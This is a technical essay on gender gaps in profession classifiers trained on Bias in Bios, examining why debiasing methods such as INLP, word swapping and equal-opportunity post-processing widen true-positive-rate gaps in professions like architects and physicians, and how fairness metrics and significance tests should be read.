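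A larger change in a profession's gender gap is not always stronger evidence of a real effect. The gap for professors moved by less than two points, but the data include so many professors that this is unlikely to be chance. The gap for rappers moved by more than three times as much, yet that change may be due to chance.

The standard errors in the table are probably too large, because the formula treats the people before and after debiasing as two separate samples when they are the same people. If most of them get the same answer both times, the true standard errors are smaller. This strengthens the case that the changes in the first six professions are real, and it also means that we can't use the formula to show that the small changes are noise. Under decoupled classifiers and augmentation, no widened gap moved by more than 1.2 of these standard errors, but a proper test requires the number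 of individual answers that changed, which Zhu and colleagues do not report.

A second argument against noise is that the same professions got worse under several methods, with architects and physicians getting worse under all four. If the professions that got worse under each method were random, the chance of two or more getting worse under all four would be about 2%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all four comparisons use the same starting figures. If the gap for architects happened to be unusually small in the original runs, every method would appear to widen it.

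Supporters of the noise explanation also can't treat a failed significance test as proof that nothing changed, because the group may be too small for the test to detect a change. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before a test can detect unfair treatment. If a program rejects 90% of all applicants, rejecting every member of a group counts as significant only if the group has at least 35 members. The gap for female rappers would have to shift by about 24 points to exceed twice its standard error in the table.

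*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends classifying such a group as unresolved rather than fairly treated, and collecting more data or combining it with similar groups. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) likewise distinguishes monitoring a gap or collecting more data from taking no action. By that standard, the equal-opportunity adjustment clearly widened the gap in six professions, and whether it did so in the other five is unresolved.

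## Why debiasing widens the gap in some professions

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the gap widened for architects and physicians under all four debiasing methods, and for software engineers, dentists and professors under three. Some of these increases are tiny and may be noise, but others are too large for that, so it makes sense to look for causes in how the methods work.

### INLP

INLP changes the numerical representation of a biography, a list of numbers that we can picture as a point in space. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender, which means finding a direction that separates women's points from men's. Write $x$ for a biography's point and $w$ for a vector of length 1 in that direction. INLP replaces every point with

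$$x'=x-(x\cdot w)\,w.$$

This step, called a projection, gives all points the same position along $w$, so the gender classifier can no longer tell them apart. INLP then trains a new gender classifier on the projected points, removes that classifier's direction, and repeats until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds for BERT. Finally, the developer retrains the profession classifier on the projected points.

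Suppose each biography is represented by only two numbers, and the first measures how much architectural vocabulary it contains. Most architects are men, so this vocabulary also suggests that the subject is a man. The direction towards women might then be $w=(-0.6,\,0.8)$, where the negative first entry means that architectural words count against the subject being a woman. Take a female and a male architect whose biographies contain the same amount of this vocabulary.

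| | Before | Position along $w$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female architect | (2, 1) | −0.4 | (1.76, 1.32) |
| Male architect | (2, −1) | −2.0 | (0.80, 0.60) |

After the projection, both have position zero along $w$, but the woman's architecture score is more than twice the man's. A profession classifier that used only this score would have treated them alike before the projection but would now favour the woman.

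Two experiments show that when group and task are correlated, removing traces of the group also removes information about the task. Holstege and colleagues made versions of Bias in Bios in which being a professor was correlated with being a man to varying degrees, then tested classifiers on biographies without that correlation. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SAL and LEACE removed more of the information about who was a professor. SPLICE, which preserves that information, did better overall and for the worst-served combination of gender and profession. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove traces of African American English from a classifier that sorted tweets by sentiment. Accuracy fell by 1 point when each sentiment contained equal numbers of tweets from both groups of speakers, and by 17 points when 80% of the positive tweets came from one group.

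The later rounds of INLP may also do damage that has little to do with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single well-chosen projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender from word vectors. When they added random projections after it, the overall changes to the vectors were the same as with INLP's many rounds. This could help explain why INLP's results for individual professions varied so much between runs, though nobody has tested that on Bias in Bios.

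Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be unpredictable in the data set as a whole and still predictable among nurses alone, so in their experiments they trained each gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession. Zhu and colleagues do not mention doing this. They also used BERT only for INLP, and the choice of representation affects the gap. Before any debiasing, Ravfogel and colleagues measured an overall gap of 20.3 points with word lists and 18.4 with BERT. A difference that size would be about half the reduction Zhu and colleagues credit to INLP.

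### Word swapping

Counterfactual data augmentation uses a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister". The developer copies each training biography, replaces every listed word with its partner, and keeps the profession the same. "Brother" and "sister" then appear equally often in surgeons' biographies, which gives a classifier trained on both versions no basis for associating surgeons with one word more than the other. The swaps do not affect clues outside the list, such as the name of a women's college.

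Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they deleted pronouns such as "he" and "she" before or after swapping. In either order, if these pronouns were the only listed words in a biography, the biography and its swapped copy would be identical, so the copy would give the classifier no information about gender. That may be why augmentation changed most of the rates so little.

### Group-specific decision rules

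Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, developed the equal-opportunity adjustment for yes/no decisions. Normally, a classifier that scores people accepts everyone above a single threshold. Their method gives each group its own threshold, chosen to match the true positive rates with as few serious errors as possible. If the classifier gives only a yes or a no, the method changes some answers at random.

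For example, a classifier that decides only whether someone is a surgeon might correctly identify 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones. Changing a quarter of the women's "no" answers to "yes" raises their rate to 70%, and changing an eighth of the men's "yes" answers to "no" lowers theirs to 70%. But these changes don't depend on who is actually a surgeon, so a quarter of the women the classifier had correctly labeled "no" are now labeled surgeons too. If the classifier is choosing among 28 professions, those women lose the correct label for their own profession.

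*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extended the rule to any number of classes. For each group and original label, the method calculates the probability of every possible new label, which makes 1,568 probabilities for two genders and 28 professions. It picks the values that keep errors low while making the true positive rates equal for both genders in every profession, then draws each person's new label at random. Taking the most likely label instead breaks the guarantee of equal rates and can even give back the original predictions.

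The extension needs a lot of data for each class and group. Putzel and Lee tested it on artificial data sets of 1,000 people and three classes. When they optimised plain accuracy, the adjusted classifier stopped predicting at least one class altogether in 30% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues cite Hardt and colleagues but do not explain how they applied a yes/no rule to 28 professions. An exact version of the extended rule would bring every gap close to zero, apart from sampling error. But their adjusted classifier still had gaps of more than 20 points in five professions, including psychologists and physicians, who number in the thousands in the test data, so they probably used a different procedure, perhaps one that adjusted each profession separately and then picked the highest score.

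### Separate classifiers

With decoupled classifiers, the developer uses each person's recorded gender to choose between the women's classifier and the men's. Each classifier can learn how one gender describes a profession, but nothing in the training makes the two true positive rates equal. Each also has less data to learn from, and the women's classifier would have only about 88 rappers.

In Zhu and colleagues' results, 50 of the 56 true positive rates changed by one point or less. These changes are surprisingly small for classifiers that were each trained on only about half of the biographies, and the paper does not discuss this.

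### Corrections that follow a profession's gender balance

For physicians, the women's rate fell slightly under all four debiasing methods, and the gap widened because the men's rate fell more, by between 0.6 and 8 points. These figures do not support the simpler explanation that debiasing helped women in a profession where the original classifier already did better with them.

The equal-opportunity adjustment, augmentation and INLP each moved the gap towards men in all eight professions where women are a clear majority: dietitian, interior designer, model, nurse, paralegal, psychologist, teacher and yoga teacher. In the other 20 professions, they moved it towards women in 15, 13 and 16 respectively. Decoupled classifiers showed no such pattern. The counts of women and men in each profession come from *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and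 Bolukbasi, 2019), whose column headings are evidently swapped, since it lists ten times as many male nurses as female ones.

In most professions, a correction that follows the gender balance should narrow the gap, because the original classifier did better with the majority gender. There are seven exceptions: architect, dentist, journalist, painter, physician, poet and professor. Women make up about half of these professions or less, yet the classifier recognised women more often than men, so the correction would tend to widen the gap.

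| Method | Widened gaps among the seven exceptions | Widened gaps among the other 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 6 | 5 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 6 | 5 |
| INLP | 4 | 0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 2 | 9 |

Apart from physicians, the exceptions all started with gaps below 2.4 points, and gaps that small can easily grow for other reasons. Accountants, attorneys, photographers and psychologists also started with small gaps, but theirs favoured the majority gender. Under the first three methods in the table, their gaps widened in 2 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 18 for the six exceptions with small gaps. The pattern therefore appears in the published figures, although it rests on few professions and some tiny changes.

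Before debiasing, the classifier's tendency to associate architects with men may have nearly cancelled some other difference in the biographies that favoured women. Removing only that tendency would widen the gap. This explanation is an inference, but for INLP it fits the two-dimensional example and a result from Ravfogel and colleagues, who found that INLP lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.88 to 0.47 with BERT. The gap for physicians is harder to explain this way, because about half of physicians are women.

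### Overshooting a small gap

A correction can also be too strong. If a profession has a gap of size $g$ and a method shifts it by $s$ points in favour of the other gender, the new size is $|g-s|$. The gap ends up wider whenever

$$s>2g.$$

For psychologists, the equal-opportunity adjustment shifted a 3.0-point gap by 28.4 points, leaving a gap of about 25 points in the opposite direction. The shift for paralegals was even larger, at 41.4 points, but their original gap was 28.8 points, so the new one was only 12.5. This counts as an improvement, even though the advantage moved from women to men. Based on average rates, the adjustment reversed the gap in 11 professions but widened it in only three of them: psychologist, software engineer and pastor.

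The rates show the reversals but not what caused them. The shifts seem to depend on a profession's gender balance at least as much as on its original gap. Across the 28 professions, the shift towards men has a correlation of about 0.8 with the share of women and about 0.7 with the original gap in women's favour. For example, psychologists (62% women) had a large shift towards men and software engineers (16% women) had a large shift towards women, although the original gaps in both professions were small.

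Small differences also grew in an experiment with an image generator. *DebFilter* (2026) measured how unevenly the generator depicted women and men in 60 occupations, on a scale where 0 means no imbalance. Debiasing reduced the imbalance from almost 1 to near 0 for most of the occupations that started out heavily male, such as pilots and mechanics. But it moderately increased the imbalance for singers and solicitors, from starting values between 0.017 and 0.067. These results support the idea that debiasing can overshoot when the initial imbalance is small, but they can't explain errors in recognising real people's professions because the experiment only measured whom the generator depicted.

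### Competition for the same biographies

A profession classifier picks the profession with the highest score, so women and men can have equal scores for one profession and still have different true positive rates. Suppose two surgeons each get a score of 0.45 for surgeon, but the woman gets 0.50 for physician and the man gets 0.40. The classifier labels only the man a surgeon. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) makes this criticism of an earlier method that imposed fairness on each score separately, and reports that the method seemed to miss exact fairness. The paper's own method applies the fairness condition to the final choice.

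To find out which professions the classifier confuses because of gendered words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gendered words. This changed 5.5% of their word-list classifier's predictions. They then looked at the biographies the classifier got right only after the swap. The last column shows how many of these the classifier had given the wrong label in the second column before the swap.

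| Actual profession | Wrong label before the swap | Gender | Share of such biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Professor | Women | 4.8% |
| Surgeon | Physician | Women | 3.8% |
| Software engineer | Professor | Women | 6.5% |
| Interior designer | Architect | Men | 4.7% |
| Paralegal | Attorney | Men | 7.1% |

These pairs show that gendered words can change the profession predicted for a biography. They don't show which professions people were assigned to after debiasing, but we can check whether Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation.

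If the original classifier tended to label men as architects and women as interior designers in doubtful cases, removing this tendency should help female architects and male interior designers, relative to the other gender in each profession. As expected, the equal-opportunity adjustment, augmentation and INLP all moved the gap for architects towards women and the gap for interior designers towards men. The gap for architects widened because it already favoured women.

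The same reasoning does not explain why the gap widened for physicians, because the men's rate fell under every method. Removing a tendency to label women as physicians and men as surgeons should have lowered the women's rate for physicians and raised the men's, which would have narrowed the gap.

The adjusted classifier may have labeled those men as something other than surgeons. Under the equal-opportunity adjustment, the men's rate rose in only five professions, all mostly female: dietitian, interior designer, paralegal, psychologist and yoga teacher. A classifier that labels more men as psychologists will find more of the male psychologists, but it may also mislabel male psychiatrists, who are physicians. By the counts in Prost and colleagues, the test data should include about 5,200 male physicians, and the adjusted classifier found about 410 fewer of them. To find out how it labeled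 them instead, we would need a table of the predicted professions for each actual profession and gender, which Zhu and colleagues do not publish.

### Other clues to gender

When a method hides one sign of gender, a classifier may rely more on others. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed this with a neural network that gives each word an attention weight. After they deleted names and pronouns and retrained the network, it gave more weight to "women" in every profession. They suggest that a classifier may use gender to tell apart otherwise similar professions with different gender balances, such as physician and surgeon. They did not test whether this widens the gap in particular professions.

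Prost and colleagues found that a standard debiasing method can make gender easier to detect. The method identifies a gender direction from word pairs such as "he" and "she", and removes it from the vectors of words that should be neutral. It leaves gender in words such as "she", whose meaning includes gender. A stronger version removes the direction from all words and gives both words in a pair the same vector. Prost and colleagues trained a neural network on Bias in Bios with each kind of vector, then tested how well a second classifier could predict gender from the network's internal representation.

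| Word vectors | Accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) | Gender predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.8 | 9.1 | 86 |
| Unchanged, gendered words deleted | 80.4 | 7.0 | 68 |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7 | 11.9 | 88 |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7 | 6.9 | 66 |

Standard debiasing widened the average gap by nearly a third. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. Each carries a weak and unreliable signal of gender. Standard debiasing removed these signals, which together had obscured the clear signal that remained in words such as "she".

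After the researchers removed the direction from all words, the average gap was still 10.3 points. It fell below its original level only when they also made the words in each pair identical. They report no margins of error and no results for single professions. The same mechanism is less likely in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues because they had deleted the pronouns, although words such as "husband" and "mother" remained.

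Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for such clues inside Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They asked it to assign a gender or a race to each of 41 occupations. They then used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, and switched off the features that most influenced its answers. Those features responded mainly to formal and technical language, not to words for gender or race.

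When Shan and Mueller switched off the race features, the model's answers became more evenly spread over the races for engineers and sheriffs, but less so for janitors and carpenters. Switching off the gender features changed almost no occupation, and the few clear changes, such as those for cooks and CEOs, were improvements. So their study shows that one intervention can reduce bias in some occupations and increase it in others, but for race rather than gender. It also measures how lopsided the model's answers are. There are no true positive rates to compare, because an occupation's name has no correct gender or race.

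### Small professions

Debiasing may go wrong where a method has few examples to learn from. *PEFTDebias* describes the reversed gaps for poets and accountants after prompt tuning as over-correction and attributes them to the limited number of examples. The researchers first trained the added input values on biographies with swapped gender words, then froze those values while training the rest of the model to predict professions. The gap score fell from 13.05 to 11.98 despite these reversals.

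But poets and accountants are not especially rare in the data set. Prost and colleagues count about 7,000 poets and 5,700 accountants, and 11 professions have fewer people than either. Those 11 include dietitians and interior designers, whose gaps shrank under prompt tuning. A simpler explanation is that the gaps for poets and accountants started small, as they did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, so a modest shift was enough to reverse them.

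In Zhu and colleagues' results, the gap widened in a smaller proportion of the 11 smallest professions than of the other 17 under every method. These results don't support the idea that small professions are at greater risk, either.

| Method | Widened among the 11 smallest | Widened among the other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 3 (27%) | 8 (47%) |
| Decoupled classifiers | 4 (36%) | 7 (41%) |
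| Counterfactual data augmentation | 2 (18%) | 9 (53%) |
| INLP | 0 (0%) | 4 (24%) |

Many of the professions with the fewest examples, such as DJ, paralegal and yoga teacher, started with very large gaps, which had more room to shrink. This could hide a real disadvantage of having few examples. To separate the effect of the starting gap from the effect of the number of examples, researchers could train on random subsets of one large profession, such as nurses, and see whether debiasing widens its gap more often as the number of examples falls.

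## Whether the true positive rate is the right thing to compare

So far, a profession has counted as getting worse when its gap in true positive rates widened. Researchers also compare women and men in other ways, and a profession that got worse by one measure may have improved by another.

### Predictive parity and group parity

Predictive parity concerns the people whom the classifier assigns to a profession. It holds when the share of them who really belong there is the same for women and men. Group parity ignores people's real professions. It holds when the classifier assigns the same share of all women and all men to the profession. In the notation used earlier, the two rates are

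$$\mathrm{PP}_{g,p}=P(Y=p\mid \hat{Y}=p,\;G=g),\qquad \mathrm{GP}_{g,p}=P(\hat{Y}=p\mid G=g),$$

and each gap is again the women's rate minus the men's.

Suppose a debiasing method makes a classifier label more women as surgeons and leaves its decisions about men unchanged.

| | Women before | Women after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
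| Surgeons among them | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Labelled as surgeons | 60 | 90 | 160 |
| Correctly labelled as surgeons | 51 | 63 | 144 |
| True positive rate | 51% | 63% | 72% |
| Predictive parity rate | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| Group parity rate | 6% | 9% | 16% |

For surgeons, the gap in true positive rates narrows from 21 points to 9, and the group parity gap narrows from 10 to 7. But only 12 of the 30 women newly labelled as surgeons are surgeons, so the predictive parity gap widens from 5 points to 20. Whether the gender gap for surgeons shrinks or grows therefore depends on the measure.

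A simple identity connects the three rates:

$$\mathrm{GP}_{g,p}\times\mathrm{PP}_{g,p}=\mathrm{TPR}_{g,p}\times P(Y=p\mid G=g).$$

For each gender, the true positive rate times the share who work in the profession equals the predictive parity rate times the share the classifier assigns to it, because both products equal the share it correctly places there. If women and men have the same true positive rate and the same predictive parity rate, the classifier must assign them to the profession in proportion to the shares who actually work in it. Group parity then fails wherever those shares differ. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that several common fairness measures conflict when groups differ in this way, except under narrow conditions.

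In Bias in Bios, some professions have very different numbers of women and men. Jourdan and colleagues count 2,002 female surgeons, about 15% of all surgeons in the data. If 46.1% of the biographies are about women, as in Kher and colleagues' sample, roughly 1.1% of the women and 5.5% of the men are surgeons, so even a perfect classifier would have a group parity gap of more than 4 points.

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) reports a much larger gap on the same data set, with a classifier that labelled 86% of men and 33% of women as professors. The paper attributes this gap to the gender make-up of the occupations, not to the model. The figures fit this explanation if the classifier had to distinguish between equal numbers of professors and nurses, which seems likely. Women are 45% of the professors and 91% of the nurses, so 86% of the men and 33% of the women in that set would really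 be professors.

A poor classifier can also do well on group parity. Kher and colleagues measured how much the predicted professions of women as a group differed from those of men. One small language model was right 47.1% of the time and had a gap of 28.3%, while another had a smaller gap of 13.3% but was right only 28.7% of the time.

### Physicians and surgeons without gender words

Jourdan and colleagues tested how neutralising gender words affects all three measures. They replaced every first name with "Camille" and gave all the biographies the pronouns and titles of a single gender. They then compared the average gaps of models trained on samples of 120,000 biographies, with and without these changes.

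| | Favoured at the start | Gap in true positive rates | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Women | Grew | Shrank |
| Surgeons | Men | Shrank | Grew |

The method widened the gap in true positive rates for physicians and narrowed it for surgeons. In both professions, the group parity gap moved in the same direction as the gap in true positive rates, and the predictive parity gap moved in the opposite direction.

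Jourdan and colleagues explain that the models labelled more women as physicians and surgeons after the change, which raised women's true positive and group parity rates and lowered their predictive parity rate. They present the fall in predictive parity as following from the definition, but it happens only if the added women belong to the profession less often than the women the model had already labelled that way. That is common, since the added cases are usually less certain.

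They name 14 professions in which the two gaps clearly moved in opposite directions: surgeons, pastors, photographers, chiropractors, teachers, journalists, architects, attorneys, nurses, composers, personal trainers, comedians, interior designers and dietitians. The list omits physicians, but their analysis shows the same conflict there, which brings the total to 15 of the 25 professions they compared. Even before the change, the measures differed on which gender the model favoured for software engineers, poets, architects, attorneys and nurses.

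Jourdan and colleagues recommend group parity for small samples because it varied least from sample to sample. This is a weak reason to prefer it. Only a few percent of people are surgeons, so the group parity gap for surgeons is a difference between two small numbers and can't vary much. Jourdan and colleagues also warn that a measure's meaning in a given application may matter more than its stability.

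*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight debiasing methods on 32 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as records of income or credit, and found that gaps in selection rates and gaps in true positive rates tended to shrink or grow together. The results for physicians and surgeons fit this pattern, because the conflict there was with predictive parity, which was not one of the three fairness measures the paper compared.

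### The same classifier on different test data

The choice of test data can also reverse a conclusion. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a classifier on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test data and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in each profession, one made by repeating biographies and the other by removing some. For each version, they calculated the correlation between professions' gaps and their shares of women in the training data.

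| Test data | Correlation for true positive rates | Correlation for predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 0.75 | −0.80 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 0.75 | −0.89 |

On the original data, the predictive parity gap favoured women more in professions with more women. With the same classifier on the balanced data, it favoured them less in those professions.

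The true positive rate doesn't depend on how many nurses of each gender are in the test data, but precision, the share of people labelled as nurses who really are nurses, does. Suppose, as an invented example, that the test data has 910 female and 90 male nurses. A classifier finds 90% of the women and 70% of the men, and also mislabels 40 women and 10 men from other professions as nurses. Its precision is 95% for women and 86% for men. If there were only 90 female nurses and nothing else changed, the 40 mislabelled women would be a larger share of the women labelled as nurses, and precision for women would drop to 67%. The true positive rates would still be 90% and 70%.

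Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test data. This has a drawback for predictive parity, because an employer who uses the classifier will encounter the real mix of nurses, so a rate measured on balanced data won't apply to the list the employer receives.

In a related experiment, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, balanced the training data instead, by repeating biographies of the rarer gender in each profession. The sizes of the gaps in true positive rates, added up over the professions, fell from 2.39 to 2.15. The total for false positive rates (the share of people outside a profession whom the classifier wrongly assigns to it) rose from 0.075 to 0.085. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the classifier's last layer, the true positive total was higher than in a model without debiasing,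 and the false positive total was lower. All four differences were statistically significant.

Researchers rarely check for such conflicts. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias. About a third did not measure how gender affected performance on any practical task, and nearly all the others used three measures or fewer, typically without explaining the choice.

### Unequal rates without unequal treatment

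A more basic objection is that women and men in the same profession may differ in ways that affect the classifier's predictions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data are representative but reflect real disparities. Even the most accurate possible model will generally perform better on some groups than others, because the groups' data differ.

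Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several kinds of difference between groups. In a "label shift", an outcome is more common in one group, but people with that outcome look alike in the data whatever their group. A model that does not use group membership then has equal true positive rates. In a "presentation shift", people with the same outcome look different depending on their group, and even the best model may have unequal rates. The paper analyses yes/no outcomes, but its reasoning also applies to a question such as whether someone is a surgeon.

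Biographies show a presentation shift. In the balanced sample described in the first section, a program could still guess gender from texts without names and pronouns, so the biographies of women and men in the same profession must differ somewhat. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may describe themselves differently or may have different specialities, but they do not separate the two explanations. For the first, they cite a study of recent MBA graduates on LinkedIn, in which women were more modest about their accomplishments and less likely to fill in free-text fields.

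A profession can also look worse after debiasing, even though nobody in it is worse off, because its men and women tend to have different specialities. Suppose 30% of female surgeons are orthopaedic surgeons and 70% are breast surgeons, while 80% of male surgeons are orthopaedic surgeons and 20% are breast surgeons.

| | Orthopaedic surgeons found | Breast surgeons found | All surgeons found |
|---|---|---|---|
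| Women, before and after debiasing | 95% | 65% | 74% |
| Men, before | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Men, after | 95% | 65% | 89% |

Before debiasing, there is no overall gap for surgeons, although the classifier finds women more often than men in both specialities. Afterwards, it treats women and men in the same speciality alike, and the overall gap is 15 points. To close that gap, a developer would have to make the classifier find breast surgeons as often as orthopaedic ones, or treat women and men in the same speciality differently. Something similar could explain why so many methods widened the gap for architects, but nobody has measured specialities in that experiment.

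Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison. The researcher picks a variable that may explain the difference, reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group, and then compares that group with the reweighted population. In the surgeon example, controlling for speciality would remove the gap after debiasing. They caution that this can hide a real failure. If the classifier misses breast surgeons only because it saw too few of them in training, the controlled comparison hides that problem. They therefore recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison.

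A separate problem is that some people are more likely to appear in the data than others, and reweighting cannot correct for this unless researchers know or assume how people came to be included. If female surgeons in private practice are more likely to have an online biography than those employed by hospitals, and the reverse is true for men, the gap in the data may be larger or smaller than the gap among all surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that the make-up of their data undermines their findings.

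Labels can also be misleading. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues of age discrimination in hiring. Classifiers that looked unbiased on the usual measures turned out to have a disparity of 10 percentage points when the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. In Bias in Bios, the label is whatever title the biography uses, so a surgeon whose biography calls her a physician counts as a physician.

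### Who bears the misses

Defenders of the true positive rate can accept all of this and reply that a recruiter's misses affect real people, whatever the cause. In the surgeon example, 26% of the women and 11% of the men don't see the hospital's advertisement after debiasing. A female breast surgeon who misses out on a job isn't helped by the fact that the classifier misses male breast surgeons just as often. The earlier finding by De-Arteaga and colleagues, that a list of recognised surgeons would be more male than the profession, also holds whatever the cause.

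De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to an argument in political philosophy that people have a general duty not to compound past injustices by acting on their results. If discrimination kept women out of some specialities, a classifier that recognises those specialities best would add to the harm.

The reply makes a good case for measuring the gap, but it doesn't show that the classifier responds to gender. The remedy depends on whether it does. If the cause is speciality, more biographies of breast surgeons would help, while removing signs of gender might do nothing.

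### Matching the metric to the decision

Researchers who count worsened professions should therefore say which metric they used, and should choose it based on what the classifier is for. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes how LinkedIn makes this choice for its own products. Where a system allocates scarce opportunities, such as places in a recruiter's search results, the company by default uses a form of predictive parity, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Where nothing scarce is being allocated, as when members look at job recommendations, LinkedIn checks whether the quality of service for each group meets a minimum standard.

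Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that predictive parity may preserve the status quo and could even harm under-represented groups. They leave that problem to other changes in the product, such as alerting recruiters when women are under-represented in their results. Predictive parity also gives no information about qualified people whom the search never lists. The true positive rate is the better first choice for the hospital that advertises only to people labelled as surgeons, because the people who lose out are surgeons who don't get that label.

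Group parity suits questions about who receives an opportunity overall, as in the Dutch ruling on Facebook's job advertisements, but the result depends on who is counted. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that Narla describes, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Among everyone in Bias in Bios, even a perfect classifier would select women as surgeons at about a fifth of the men's rate. Among surgeons alone, the selection rate is the true positive rate, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures put the women's rate at 77% of the men's, just below the threshold. Whether the guideline applies to such a classifier is a legal question.

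Reporting a second metric helps catch improvements that appear only on the first. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, found no statistically detectable difference between women's and men's overall outcomes, but it did find substantial disparities that the overall figures hid. The hospital could narrow its gap in true positive rates by labelling far more women as surgeons, most of them wrongly, and those women might then miss advertisements for their own professions. The predictive parity gap would reveal this. A recruiter who interviews everyone on a short list might put predictive parity first and use the true positive rate to check whom the list leaves out.

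Zhu and colleagues published only true positive rates for each profession, so readers can't tell from these figures how many professions got worse by predictive parity.

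## How to break a result down by profession and read the share that got worse

Anyone who has a classifier's predictions for each person in the test data can work out in which professions a debiasing method widened the gender gap, by how much, and how certain each change is. The result is a table with one row per profession.

### Filling in a row

1. Count the women and the men in the test data who really belong to the profession.
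2. Calculate the true positive rate for each gender before and after debiasing, using the same people both times.
3. Subtract the men's rate from the women's and keep the sign. Then record how much the size of the gap changed.
4. Put an interval around that change by paired resampling.
5. Train the original classifier again with other random seeds and no debiasing, and record how far the same gap moves.

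The row needs both the women's and the men's rate because a gap of zero can hide a complete failure. *Balancing the Scales* trained profession classifiers on Bias in Bios by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for correct answers. Two of these classifiers failed to recognise anyone in two very small professions. Both rates there were zero, so the gap was also zero, which improved the gap score.

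The sign of the gap matters for a similar reason. Another classifier in the same paper, LinUCB, had a gap score of 15.5 points, which fell to 12.2 when it received larger rewards for correct answers about the rarer gender in each profession. But the general pattern reversed. In professions with many women, such as nursing, LinUCB did better with women before the change and better with men afterwards.

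Paired resampling starts from a list of the people in one profession, with each person's gender and whether the classifier got them right before and after debiasing. A computer randomly draws a new list of the same length, allowing the same person to appear more than once but keeping the numbers of women and men fixed. It recalculates the change in the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of these recalculated changes. Because each person's before and after outcomes stay together, people whose outcome didn't change add nothing to the uncertainty.

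For one gender, a formula gives nearly the same answer. If the classifier gains $k$ people and loses $l$ out of $n$, the rate changes by $(k-l)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(k+l)-\frac{(k-l)^2}{n}}.$$

The test data should include about 4,747 male physicians, and the classifier correctly identified about 184 fewer of them after debiasing with INLP. If it lost 184 and gained none, the standard error of the change is 0.28 percentage points. If it lost 500 and gained 316, the standard error is 0.60 points. Treating the before and after results as two separate samples, even though they cover the same people, would give 0.87 points in both cases and can lead a researcher to dismiss a real change as noise.

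Resampling people doesn't capture the randomness in training. To include it, a researcher can train the classifier with several seeds, both with and without debiasing, and randomly pick one run of each kind for each resample.

### Five rows for INLP

The table applies the procedure to the four professions whose gap widened under INLP, and to rappers, whose gap narrowed. The rates come from Zhu and colleagues, and each number of people is a quarter of the count in *Balancing the Scales*.

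| Profession | Women and men tested (approx.) | Women found (%) | Men found (%) | Gap, women minus men | Change in size, with interval | Typical change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 600 and 1,929 | 57.79 → 64.94 | 55.91 → 58.40 | +1.9 → +6.5 | +4.66 (0.1 to 9.2) | 0.6 |
| Physician | 4,895 and 4,747 | 95.20 → 94.79 | 78.45 → 74.57 | +16.8 → +20.2 | +3.47 (−2.0 to 8.9) | 0.4 |
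| Dentist | 1,288 and 2,332 | 92.21 → 92.01 | 89.91 → 89.63 | +2.3 → +2.4 | +0.08 (−0.4 to 0.6) | 0.1 |
| Professor | 13,323 and 16,205 | 87.98 → 86.84 | 87.79 → 86.93 | +0.2 → −0.1 | +0.25 (−0.4 to 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Rapper | 34 and 318 | 68.48 → 74.78 | 84.07 → 77.80 | −15.6 → −3.0 | −10.11 (−14.1 to −6.2) | 1.5 |

The last two columns are substitutes because Zhu and colleagues publish neither individual answers nor a second set of runs without debiasing. The intervals therefore reflect only the variation between their five runs. The final column uses the spread of the original classifier's gaps to estimate how much the averages of two sets of five runs without debiasing would typically differ.

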